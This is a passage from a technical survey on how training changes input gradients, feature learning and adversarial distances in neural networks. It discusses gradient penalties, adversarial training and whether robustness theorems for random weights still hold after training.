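When we multiply these norms over all the layers, the hidden widths cancel, so the upper bound on the input gradient does not depend on the width. For a network with one output, the condition also requires the last layer's weight vector to have length of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With random weights, the input gradient then starts near $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the two-layer network with output scale $1/n$, and has to grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$.

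The usual initialisation violates this condition. It gives the last layer's weight vector a length of about 1, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times too large, and the input gradient starts at order one. Yang, Simon and Bernstein show that their condition is equivalent to a scaling called the maximal update parametrisation, which lets engineers tune learning rates on a narrow model and reuse them for a wide one. In networks that follow this scaling, we should expect a growth factor of 64 at width 4,096, and it does not mean the trained network is unusually steep.

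### Do the first-layer weights reflect the gradient?

The directions to which a trained network responds most strongly can be read from the average gradient outer product,

$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

The mean squared slope of the network along a unit vector $z$ is $z^\top G z$, and the mean squared length of the gradient is the trace of $G$. If a few eigenvalues make up most of the trace, the network is sensitive mainly to input changes along a few directions.

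Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that training makes $W_1^\top W_1$, where $W_1$ is the first weight matrix, proportional to $G$, and that a similar relation holds in every later layer. The first layer would then amplify each input direction according to how much that direction influences the output. In four tasks on photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices was between 0.970 and 0.998. Across 121 classification tasks on tabular data, the median correlation exceeded 0.85. The correlation was higher in narrower networks and in networks with initial weights near zero, where feature learning is strongest.

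The matrices can reveal which parts of an image the network uses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, and both matrices showed that it relied mostly on the eyes. Replacing the lips in all the test images with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

High correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two matrices are related even before training. The input gradient is $W_1^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the first layer's output. If the vectors $g$ point equally in all directions on average, $G$ is proportional to $W_1^\top W_1$. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives an example with five linear layers in which the cosine similarity between $W_1^\top W_1$ and a power of $G$ was 0.915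 before training and 1.000 afterwards. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reduced this problem by starting the first layer near zero, and for the tabular tasks they also subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices.

Later work replaced strict proportionality with a power of $G$. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the square root for networks with one hidden layer, and notes that the similarity is typically high but depends on the initialisation, architecture, data and training procedure. For linear networks with $L$ layers, Tansley and colleagues proved that

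$$W_1^\top W_1 = G^{1/L}$$

throughout training, if the layers start out balanced and training follows gradient flow. With weight decay, the relation also emerges from unbalanced starts, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially with time. It follows that depth strongly concentrates the gradient. In a network of five layers, if the first layer amplifies one direction twice as much as another, the whole network amplifies it 32 times as much.

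The relation can fail in nonlinear networks. Tansley and colleagues consider the function $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$, which a network with two hidden units represents exactly. Its first-layer weights treat the two inputs separately, so $W_1^\top W_1$ is the identity matrix. But both inputs often affect the output at once, which gives $G$ nonzero off-diagonal entries. So no power of $G$ is proportional to the identity.

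Two functions can be nearly equal and have very different gradients. The function $\tfrac{1}{k}\cos(k^2 x_1) + x_2$ never differs from $x_2$ by more than $1/k$, but its slope along $x_1$ reaches $k$. Fitting a target accurately therefore does not determine the input gradient.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative from the fact that the gradient of the regularised loss is zero at the end of training. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, multiplying this condition by $W^\top$ gives

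$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{N\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top ,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and $\nabla_h \ell_i$ is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to $h_i$. This holds exactly for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, but only once training has converged. For most of training, the two sides have a low correlation.

To distinguish the two proposals, Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a task with the target $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, where nearly all the data lie at the point $(1,1,0,0)$. The target's gradient there is nonzero only in $x_1$ and $x_2$, so those inputs dominate $G$. The rare remaining examples make the network learn the much larger term $x_3x_4$, so most of its weight goes to $x_3$ and $x_4$. The cosine similarity of $W_1^\top W_1$ was below 0.068 with $G$ and 0.994 with their formula. These data are highly artificial,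 and Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the two formulas usually give similar results.

Experiments also suggest, independently of either formula, that training concentrates the gradient. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares networks trained on a version of the exclusive-or problem from small and large initial weights. Those with small initial weights learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, while those with large initial weights, which trained lazily, kept random projections of every input. The networks that learned features were also more robust to noise that moved inputs off the surface containing the data, but noise along the surface affected both kinds similarly.

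*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a network with 784 inputs. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay in one seven-dimensional subspace eliminated about two thirds of the perturbation's effect, while removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace barely changed it. If the perturbations pointed in random directions, seven dimensions would contain less than 1% of their squared length.

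### Does feature learning explain the measured growth?

The $\sqrt{n}$ effect does not account for most of the growth that Khromov and Singh measured in fully connected networks. It would make the growth factor 16 times larger at width 65,536 than at width 256, but the measured factor was smaller in the wider network, 40 compared with 63. We would expect this from the usual initialisation, because the gradient starts at about 0.35 at both widths.

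A 40-fold growth does not require the features to change much either. In the two-layer network with output scale $1/\sqrt{n}$ and width 65,536, raising the gradient by 14 requires the weight vectors to move by at least $14/256$ on average, or about 5% of their length, ignoring the effect of units that switch on or off. The output layer could also produce this growth on its own. With PyTorch's default initialisation, the active half of the first layer stretches an input by a factor of about 16.5. To reach a gradient of 14, the output weights would have to change by about 0.85 in Frobenius norm, less than half their initial norm of 1.83.

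With a single learning rate for both layers, ordinary SGD begins training a wide network by changing mostly how it combines its random features, and much less the features themselves. This is because, with the same initialisation, the derivative of a logit with respect to the output weights is about $\sqrt{n/40}$ times as long as its derivative with respect to the first-layer weights, where $n$ is the width and 40 is the number of inputs. This ratio is 2.5 at width 256 and about 40 at width 65,536.

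The wide network was still not lazy in the strict sense. The product of its layers' spectral norms grew tenfold, which requires at least one layer to have changed by at least about half its initial Frobenius norm. In the lazy limit, this relative change would shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If most of the growth was in the output layer, as the derivatives suggest, the network's weights changed substantially while its features stayed nearly fixed. Comparing the hidden activations before and after training would test this directly.

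## Does a larger input gradient make a network easier to fool?

A larger input gradient makes a network easier to fool only if the margin does not grow in proportion. To first order, the adversarial distance is the margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient, and training usually increases both. This formula is limited because trained networks are close to linear only over very short distances.

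### The ratio of margin to gradient

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant leaves every prediction and adversarial distance unchanged, because the factor cancels in the ratio of margin to gradient. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this fact to defend against attackers who can see only a network's scores. It multiplies the logits by a random factor, which distorts the score differences that guide the attacker's search. This makes the search harder without moving the decision boundary.

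Training usually raises the margin and the gradient by different factors. The table starts from the single linear neuron's typical margin of 0.67 and shows how the $\ell_2$ distance changes when the gradient grows 40-fold.

| | Margin | Gradient | First-order distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Margin unchanged | 0.67 | 40 | 0.017 |
| Margin grows 15-fold | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
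| Margin grows 40-fold | 27 | 40 | 0.67 |

With a margin of 10, the 40-fold growth shortens the distance by a factor of only 2.7. Such a margin is realistic for a well-fitted example, since with two classes it corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 0.00005.

For a ReLU network without biases, the ratio has a simple geometric meaning. The margin then equals $\nabla m(x) \cdot x$, so

$$\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2} = \|x\|_2 \cos\theta ,$$

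where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the margin's gradient. The gradient's length has dropped out. If the image has norm 55, the cosine is 0.012 before training and 0.0045 when the margin is 10 and the gradient 40. To first order, training makes such a network easier to fool only by turning the gradient closer to perpendicular to the input.

### Distances in random and trained networks

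De Palma and colleagues, who proved the robustness guarantee for random weights, also tested how training changes adversarial distances. They used residual networks with three blocks and no batch normalisation or dropout. The networks learned to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, and to separate CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from those of cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. De Palma and colleagues trained them with cross-entropy loss and Adam for 15 epochs on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with several methods and recorded the smallest change that succeeded, measured in the $\ell_1$ norm.

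On real MNIST images, the median distance was about the same in trained and random networks. On CIFAR-10, training shortened it to about a third. When the attacked images were made of random pixel values, training shortened the distances on both tasks.

These experiments measured distances, not gradients, but they still imply that the MNIST networks became steeper. The networks classified most real images with high confidence, which requires large margins. If the margin grows and the distance to the boundary does not, the average slope between the image and the boundary must grow as much as the margin. A possible explanation for the random images is that training also steepens the function there but raises the margin less, although the experiments did not test this.

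De Palma and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference between the datasets:

- **The images.** MNIST digits all have a black background and roughly fill the frame, while CIFAR-10 objects vary in size, angle and background. A network may therefore find it easier to place MNIST images far from any boundary.
- **Overfitting.** The CIFAR-10 networks reached 98.8% accuracy on the training images but only 82.5% on the test images, so they may have relied on noise-like patterns that small changes can disrupt. On MNIST, the two figures were 99.8% and 99.4%.
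- **The training method.** Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are known to be less robust than networks trained by Bayesian inference, to which the guarantee extends under certain assumptions.

The training method was the same on both datasets, so it cannot explain why only the CIFAR-10 distances fell on real images. De Palma and colleagues point out that very close images with different labels would also force the boundary nearer, but Risse and colleagues found that the closest images of different classes are further apart in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST. The experiment cannot separate the other two explanations, because the datasets differ in both respects.

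The attacks give only upper limits on the true distances, since a closer adversarial example may exist. If the attacks worked less well on trained networks than on random ones, training shortened the true distances by more than it shortened the measured distances.

### How far the linear approximation reaches

The first-order formula assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested how far from an image this kind of approximation holds. They studied image encoders, which turn an image into a vector of features. In an ordinary classifier, the encoder is everything before the last linear layer.

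For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they moved the input along 2,048 random directions and compared the change in the features with the change predicted by the Jacobian. They recorded the smallest distance at which either the average squared length of the change differed from the prediction by more than about 10%, or the average cosine between the actual and predicted changes fell below 0.9. They measured this distance in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. For a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, one grey level is a Euclidean distance of 1.52.

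| Encoder | Median range before training (grey levels) | Median range after training (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network | 13.2 | 0.12 |
| ViT-S/16, a vision transformer | 6.9 | 0.16 |

The ranges differ by a factor of about 50 before training but are nearly equal afterward. The trained ranges are also shorter than the error from rounding pixel values to whole numbers, about 0.29 grey levels. Across seven trained encoders, including some trained without labels, the median range was between 0.05 and 0.31.

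The range shrinks mostly early in training. When Szymkowiak and colleagues tracked a ConvNeXt-T over 128 epochs, its range stayed above 13 grey levels for the first third of an epoch, then fell to 1.4 by the end of the first epoch and to 0.17 by the end of training.

These ranges do not measure the size of the gradient. Multiplying all the features by 100 makes the Jacobian 100 times larger but leaves the range unchanged, because the actual and predicted changes grow by the same factor. A linear function has an unlimited range no matter how steep it is.

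Experiments with shuffled labels also suggest that the two quantities can move in different directions. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the linear range was 2.5 times longer with shuffled labels than with true ones, and 3.2 times longer when they replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, a smooth alternative. Khromov and Singh found that shuffled labels also made the largest gradient bigger, as long as the network could fit them. The two groups used different networks and measured different outputs, so the comparison is indirect.

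Beyond the linear range, the features of the ReLU networks trained on true labels moved further than the Jacobian predicted for 85% of test images. With shuffled labels, this happened for none of them. But the effect depends on training from scratch. In encoders pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on 1,000 images with shuffled labels, the features still moved further than predicted. The linear range stayed the same for ResNet-50, about doubled for ConvNeXt-T and grew fivefold for ViT-S/16.

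The Jacobian can also overestimate how far the features move. The approximation failed even sooner along the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive than along random directions. A step of 1.17 grey levels in the most sensitive direction typically moved the features at most 18% of the predicted distance. The Jacobian's spectral norm therefore greatly overestimates the effect of a larger step in that direction.

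### Testing the distance formula with an attack

DeepFool is an attack based on the first-order formula. It treats the classifier as linear, finds the nearest class boundary under that assumption and steps 2% past it. If the label has not changed, it repeats the calculation from the new point. On a linear classifier, the first step would always succeed.

Szymkowiak and colleagues ran DeepFool on four ImageNet classifiers, and the first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. In 77% to 90% of images, the step was longer than the linear range in that direction. Most of these longer steps failed to change the label, while most of the shorter ones succeeded.

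In these networks, the formula tends to underestimate the distance to the boundary along the attack direction, but it still gives a reasonable order of magnitude. After the first step, the difference between the two class scores had typically changed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, depending on the classifier. Many of the failed steps therefore stopped a little short of the boundary, and DeepFool usually needed only a few more.

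The first step also gives an estimate of the margin-to-gradient ratio in trained classifiers. The step's median length was 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels, or a Euclidean distance of 0.09 to 0.20. Dividing the pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.225 makes this distance about 0.4 to 0.9, close to the 0.67 for the untrained linear neuron. The comparison is loose because the neuron separates only two classes, while these classifiers separate 1,000. An untrained network with 1,000 classes would typically start closer to a boundary than the neuron, since its two largest logits are usually close together.

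### What happens when training makes gradients smaller

If large gradients contribute to vulnerability, penalising them during training should help. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested this on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer. For each image, they minimised

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla L\|_1 ,$$

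where $L$ is the cross-entropy, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ is the attack's budget per pixel value and $\sigma = 0.225$ is the standard deviation used to rescale the pixels. Without its weight of 1.2, the second term is the first-order estimate of how much an $\ell_\infty$ attack can raise the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the same link between loss gradients and vulnerability.

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly without an attack and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with three budgets.

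| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalised network achieved more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the largest budget, although its training included no attacked images. It also needed about 60% as much computation as adversarial training. Both methods reduced accuracy on unattacked images by 6 to 7 percentage points.

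The penalty acts on the loss gradient, which a network can shrink by becoming more confident instead of less steep. Higher confidence alone would not move the decision boundary, so the high robust accuracy is evidence that the penalty did more than raise confidence. The training recipe also used label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by setting the target probability slightly below 1.

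The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, where robust accuracy reached only 6.8% and accuracy on unattacked images fell to 16.9%. With GELUs, the figures were 30.0% and 60.3%, close to the results of adversarial training. To reduce the penalty, gradient descent has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and this derivative does not capture the jumps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to this lack of smoothness, which may also explain why earlier work found gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training.

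The gradient's direction matters as well as its length. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin Transformer so that its logit gradients resembled a map of the edges in each image. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, even though the objective did not limit the gradient's length. Training could still have changed the length as a side effect.

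### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training reduces gradients even though its objective has no gradient term. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared public ImageNet models and found that the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For the base-size Swin Transformer, the figures were 3,892 and 37. Differences in the networks' confidence also affect these figures.

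Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain the reduction for a close variant of adversarial training. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output $f$, which should be low for class 0 and high for class 1. Their objective adds weight decay and $\varepsilon$ times the following penalty to the usual training loss:

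$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} \frac{\max f - f(x_i)}{\varepsilon} \;+ \sum_{i:\,y_i=1} \frac{f(x_i) - \min f}{\varepsilon}\right) .$$

The maximum and minimum are over all inputs within the attack budget $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$. Each term is the largest harmful change in the output divided by the budget, so it is a slope over a finite distance. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the slope becomes the dual norm of the gradient, which is the $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

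In their theorem, the number of examples and the width grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates. For example, with $n$ examples, the network could have $n$ hidden units, and the budget and the weight decay could both equal $n^{-1/3}$. The trained networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, this one minimises the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity that comes from weight decay.

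Scaling down the output would reduce the gradient but leave the margin-to-gradient ratio unchanged, so the network would be no more robust. It would also generally raise the expected loss. The limiting function must therefore have a small gradient for some other reason, such as changing more gradually between the classes.

The theorem covers only two classes, one hidden layer and a vanishing attack budget. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions, not including cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments with larger networks and standard adversarial training, where the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient fell in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Even a small attack budget during training lowered the norm substantially while keeping accuracy close to that of non-adversarial training.

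Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that adversarial training also moves the decision boundary farther from the images. They searched for the nearest boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. In an ordinary network, a change of Euclidean length 0.1 was enough to alter the label of 46% of the images. In an adversarially trained network, a change of length 0.5 was enough for 28% of the images, and one of length 1 for 60%. The typical distance to the boundary was therefore at least about five times longer in the adversarially trained network. The training method affected boundary distances much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

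### Why a small gradient can mislead

A small loss gradient can reflect a network's confidence rather than its robustness. In a two-class network with a margin of 10 and a margin gradient of length 40, the loss gradient has a length of only about 0.002. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces that length to about $10^{-41}$ without moving the decision boundary. An attack that follows the loss gradient may then fail because the gradient is almost zero.

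The ordinary ResNet-50 in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison appears to show this effect. An attack that takes ten steps along the loss gradient failed on 0.25% of the images. On those images, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient was 0.030, about 100,000 times smaller than the average of 3,021 on images where the attack succeeded. But AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not need gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the small gradients did not protect those images from it.

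Gradients can also be small at an image and larger nearby. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined ResNet-50 encoders adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 5. At the largest budget, the feature change that the Jacobian predicted for a random direction was about 41 times smaller than without adversarial training. But the range over which this linear prediction held stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels at every budget. At a distance of 37 grey levels, the features of the encoder trained with the largest budget moved about 26 times further than the Jacobian predicted. Without adversarial training, the largest discrepancy was a factor of 1.6.

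The linear range of ResNet-50 was 0.23 grey levels without adversarial training, 0.38 to 0.46 after adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ budgets between 1/255 and 4/255, and only 0.09 with a budget of 8/255. The gradient at the image does not accurately describe a change of several grey levels in any of these encoders.

A network can respond to changes along a direction in which its derivative is zero. The ResNet-50 encoder turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features, so the Jacobian must predict no change along at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. Szymkowiak and colleagues moved images along these directions. For most images in the trained encoders, a change of around one grey level was enough to move the features as far as the Jacobian predicts for a random direction.

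How easily a network is fooled also depends on the shape of its decision boundary. Around each image, Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular directions that lead to a boundary, and the distance to it increased slowly from one direction to the next. Even along the tenth direction, a change of length 0.25 altered the ordinary network's label for 89% of the images. With ten classes, the gradients of the logit differences at an image span at most nine dimensions, so they cannot account for all 50 directions.

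The ordinary network's boundaries near the images curved away from them on average, but at every boundary point that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary also curved towards the image in some directions. Adversarial training flattened these boundaries and moved them further from the images. Two networks with the same margin and gradient at an image can therefore differ in robustness if their gradients change differently between the image and the boundary.

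## Which conclusions of the random-weight theorems survive training?

Ordinary training breaks at least one assumption in every proof about random weights, but some conclusions still hold. To first order, whether a conclusion about distance holds depends on which grows more, the margin or the gradient. If the gradient grows more, robustness guarantees become too optimistic, while vulnerability results remain true but understate the problem. Conclusions about how distances scale with the number of inputs hold up better than conclusions about the distances themselves.

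### When the margin and the gradient both grow

Let $M$ be the factor by which training changes the size of the margin at an input, and $G$ the factor by which it changes the dual norm of the margin's gradient there. Then

$$\frac{\text{distance after training}}{\text{distance before training}} \;\approx\; \frac{M}{G}.$$

The 40- to 63-fold growth that Khromov and Singh measured is only a rough guide to $G$, because it is the growth of the largest Jacobian norm in the training set. It also does not determine $M$.

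The formula is exact for the linear neuron with 3,072 inputs. This neuron starts with a typical margin of 0.67 and a gradient of length 1. The table shows three ways training could raise its margin to 10.

| What training does | $M$ | $G$ | $\ell_2$ distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all the weights by 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Fits 100 mutually perpendicular inputs | 15 | 2.05 | 4.9 |
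| Fits two inputs with opposite labels, 0.5 apart | 15 | at least 40 | at most 0.25 |

In the second row, each input has a norm of 55, so an output of 10 needs a component of only $10/55 = 0.18$ along that input. A hundred such components have a combined length of 1.8, and the rest of the random starting vector brings the total to 2.05. In the third row, the output must change by 20 over a distance of 0.5.

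The consequences differ for guarantees, which are lower bounds on the distance, and vulnerability results, which are upper bounds.

| | Guarantee computed before training | Vulnerability result |
|---|---|---|
| $G = M$ | Still accurate | Still accurate |
| $G > M$ | Too optimistic | True, but understates the vulnerability |
| $G < M$ | True, but understates the robustness | May be false |

A loose guarantee can stay true even if training shrinks the typical distance somewhat. For the linear neuron, the guarantee of De Palma and colleagues gives an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.21 at a failure probability of 50%, while the typical distance is about 10. The typical distance would fall below that radius only if $G/M$ exceeded about 48. If $G = 63$, the guarantee would be false with an unchanged margin, but with $M = 15$ the distance would shrink only 4.2-fold and the guarantee would still be numerically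 correct, although the proof would no longer support it.

Experiments suggest that $M/G$ varies between tasks. De Palma and colleagues measured median distances that imply a ratio of about 1 on MNIST and about a third on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues let the weights move further from their starting values, the gradient and the step needed to change the label both became longer, so to first order the margin must have grown faster than the gradient.

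### Where the proofs break

Part of the argument by Bubeck and colleagues holds for any network, trained or not. One of their lemmas implies that if the gradient changes by less than half its length within a distance $2|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ of $x$, then a step of that length along or against the gradient, whichever moves the output towards zero, changes the sign of the output. They need random weights only to show that the step is short and that the gradient meets this condition.

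In the random-weight theorems, the output stays small because the random output signs are independent of the hidden activations, so most of the hidden units' contributions cancel. Training makes the signs depend on the activations, and even a weak dependence in each unit can break the bound on the output. For example, with 10,000 ReLU units whose activations have a typical size of 0.7, raising the average product of activation and output sign from 0 to 0.1 raises the output to $10{,}000 \times 0.1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$.

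Dependence between weights also changes the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues obtain a gradient length of about one only because the contributions of different paths through the network are uncorrelated. In a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units, an average correlation of 0.01 between these contributions would multiply the mean square of each derivative by $1 + 4095 \times 0.01$, or about 42, making the gradient about 6.5 times longer. Negative correlations could instead shorten it, so the proof no longer gives a lower bound on its length. Daniely and Schacham's proof requires each layer to be able to produce a sizeable output in every direction, which a trained layer dominated by a few directions may be unable to do.

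The assumption of fixed variance matters mainly for the result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose path count relies on He initialisation. If training raised the weight variance by half in each of six layers but kept the weights independent, the gradient would grow by a factor of $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$. In a ReLU network without biases, the output would grow by the same factor, so the distances would not change.

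When outputs are normally distributed, many inputs lie near the decision boundary. In the last step of Montanari and Wu's proof for one hidden layer, the output tends to a normal variable, and the attack moves it towards zero by a fixed amount. For ReLUs, the output has a standard deviation of 0.71, so an attack that moves it by 1 changes its sign with probability 84%. If training made all outputs 15 times larger without making the attack more effective, that probability would fall to about 8%.

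One prediction based on the normal distribution partly survives training. De Palma and colleagues expected the share of images within a given distance of the boundary to grow in proportion to that distance, because the density of a normal variable is nearly flat around zero. In trained networks, they found this linear pattern for images of random pixels, except at the largest distances. For training and test images, the pattern also failed at the smallest distances, because confident predictions leave few of these images close to the boundary.

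The proofs that construct an adversarial example still work when the gradient is much longer than one, because they use only a lower bound on its length. But they also require the gradient to remain stable along the step, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* leaves open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in this way. Experiments by Szymkowiak and colleagues suggest that they often do not. Still, the first step of their DeepFool attack typically achieved most of the predicted change in the score difference, so a step twice as long, as in the lemma of Bubeck and colleagues, might often succeed.

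### Why rescaling preserves a guarantee that learning can break

The guarantee of De Palma and colleagues has two constants. The first, $C$, sets a minimum for the typical output, and the second limits how fast the output changes relative to $C$. We call the second constant $B$ instead of $M$, because $M$ already stands for the growth of the margin. The guaranteed radius is proportional to $1/B$ and does not depend on $C$.

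The proof tracks both constants through the layers. Doubling one layer's weights doubles the outputs and the differences between them, which doubles $C$ and leaves $B$ unchanged. Doubling the weights in each of 20 successive layers would multiply $C$ by about a million without changing the guaranteed radius. Biases don't weaken the bound either, because they can only increase the typical output and don't raise the limit on differences between outputs.

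Training changes the mean output, which no choice of variances can represent. Before training, the output at any input is positive for half of the random draws and negative for the other half, so its mean is zero. After successful training, the network labels a training example correctly for nearly every draw, so the mean there is close to plus or minus the margin. The proof then fails at its first step, which predicts the outputs near $x_0$ from the output at $x_0$ using the formula for a normal process with mean zero.

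Close inputs with opposite labels cause further damage. Suppose that every training run produces outputs of $+\gamma$ and $-\gamma$ at two inputs of norm $\|x\|$ that are a distance $\delta$ apart. The condition on typical outputs requires $C \leq \gamma/\|x\|$, and the condition on differences requires $2\gamma \leq BC\delta$. Together they give

$$B \;\geq\; \frac{2\|x\|}{\delta}.$$

The margin cancels, so a smaller margin would not lower the minimum value of $B$. With a norm of 55 and a distance of 1, $B$ must be at least 110. Even if the outputs still followed a zero-mean Gaussian process, the guaranteed radius would be at least 110 times smaller than for an untrained, fully connected network.

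De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that such data can make their guarantee fail. If two images differ by 0.2 in a single pixel value and have opposite labels, a network that fits both has a boundary within an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.2 of each, but the guarantee for 3,072 inputs allows a boundary within 0.21 in at most half of all cases. Clean image datasets do not force this failure. In the CIFAR-10 images that Risse and colleagues measured, the closest pair from different classes was 3.61 apart in $\ell_2$, and the $\ell_1$ distance is never smaller than the $\ell_2$.

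An untrained network would rarely produce such labels. The part of the theorem about a single direction implies that a random fully connected network has a boundary between the two images with probability at most about 0.2%. This is why De Palma and colleagues expect any extension to trained networks to require labels that look "typical" of the untrained network. The labels of real images may not meet this condition.

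### Directions that training does not change

If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, training does not change the parts of the first-layer weight vectors perpendicular to that subspace, as in the linear model discussed earlier.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, used this fact to extend the random-weight argument to trained networks. They consider one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs with fixed output weights. If $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions lie outside the data subspace and $k$ units are active at $x$, the gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

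$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. On CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If they accounted for all of it, $\ell$ would be 2,856, and with half the units active the bound would be 0.48. The typical length would be about 0.68.

The gradient barely grows in directions outside the subspace, so a larger margin makes the network more robust to changes in those directions. Before training, the output is typically about 0.5 in magnitude, and the first-order distance to the boundary outside the subspace is about 0.7. If training raises the output to 10 and half the units stay active, that distance becomes about 15, which is more than a quarter of the input's norm. Attacks that also use directions within the subspace may need a far smaller change, because training can make the gradient much steeper there.

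Melamed and colleagues also prove that an adversarial example exists outside the subspace, at a distance proportional to the output. A single direction works for every input in the subspace. But the proof requires $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units for the CIFAR-10 figures. They describe this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

The training method determines how much of the random gradient remains. Reducing the variance of the initial weights from $1/d$ to $1/(2d^2)$ limits the gradient outside the subspace to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the unused weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, less than 1% of their initial size remains after 100,000 steps.

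Melamed and colleagues also tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, including on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a larger factor increased the distance to the boundary for attacks outside the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect for attacks within the subspace.

### Scaling with input dimension

The random-weight theorems contain an exponent and a constant. If each input coordinate has a size of about 1, the adversarial distance relative to the input's norm after training is roughly

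$$A\,\frac{M}{G}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $A$ is the constant before training. The $1/\sqrt{d}$ scaling survives as long as $M/G$ does not itself change with $d$, even if training makes every distance much shorter.

For the linear neuron, the relative distance before training is 1.2% with 3,072 inputs and 0.17% with 150,528, a sevenfold difference. If training divides both distances by 3, the difference is still sevenfold. But if training divides only the distance for the larger images by 3, the difference becomes 21-fold, and a power law fitted to the two sizes would have an exponent of −0.78 instead of −0.5. Measurements at a single image size cannot distinguish these two cases.

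Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found this scaling in networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. They also tested high-resolution images, about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes, which they shrank from 256 pixels a side to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on dimension in essentially the same way. With adversarial training, however, the 256-pixel images gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the shrunken ones, so extra pixels can help if the network is trained to use them well.

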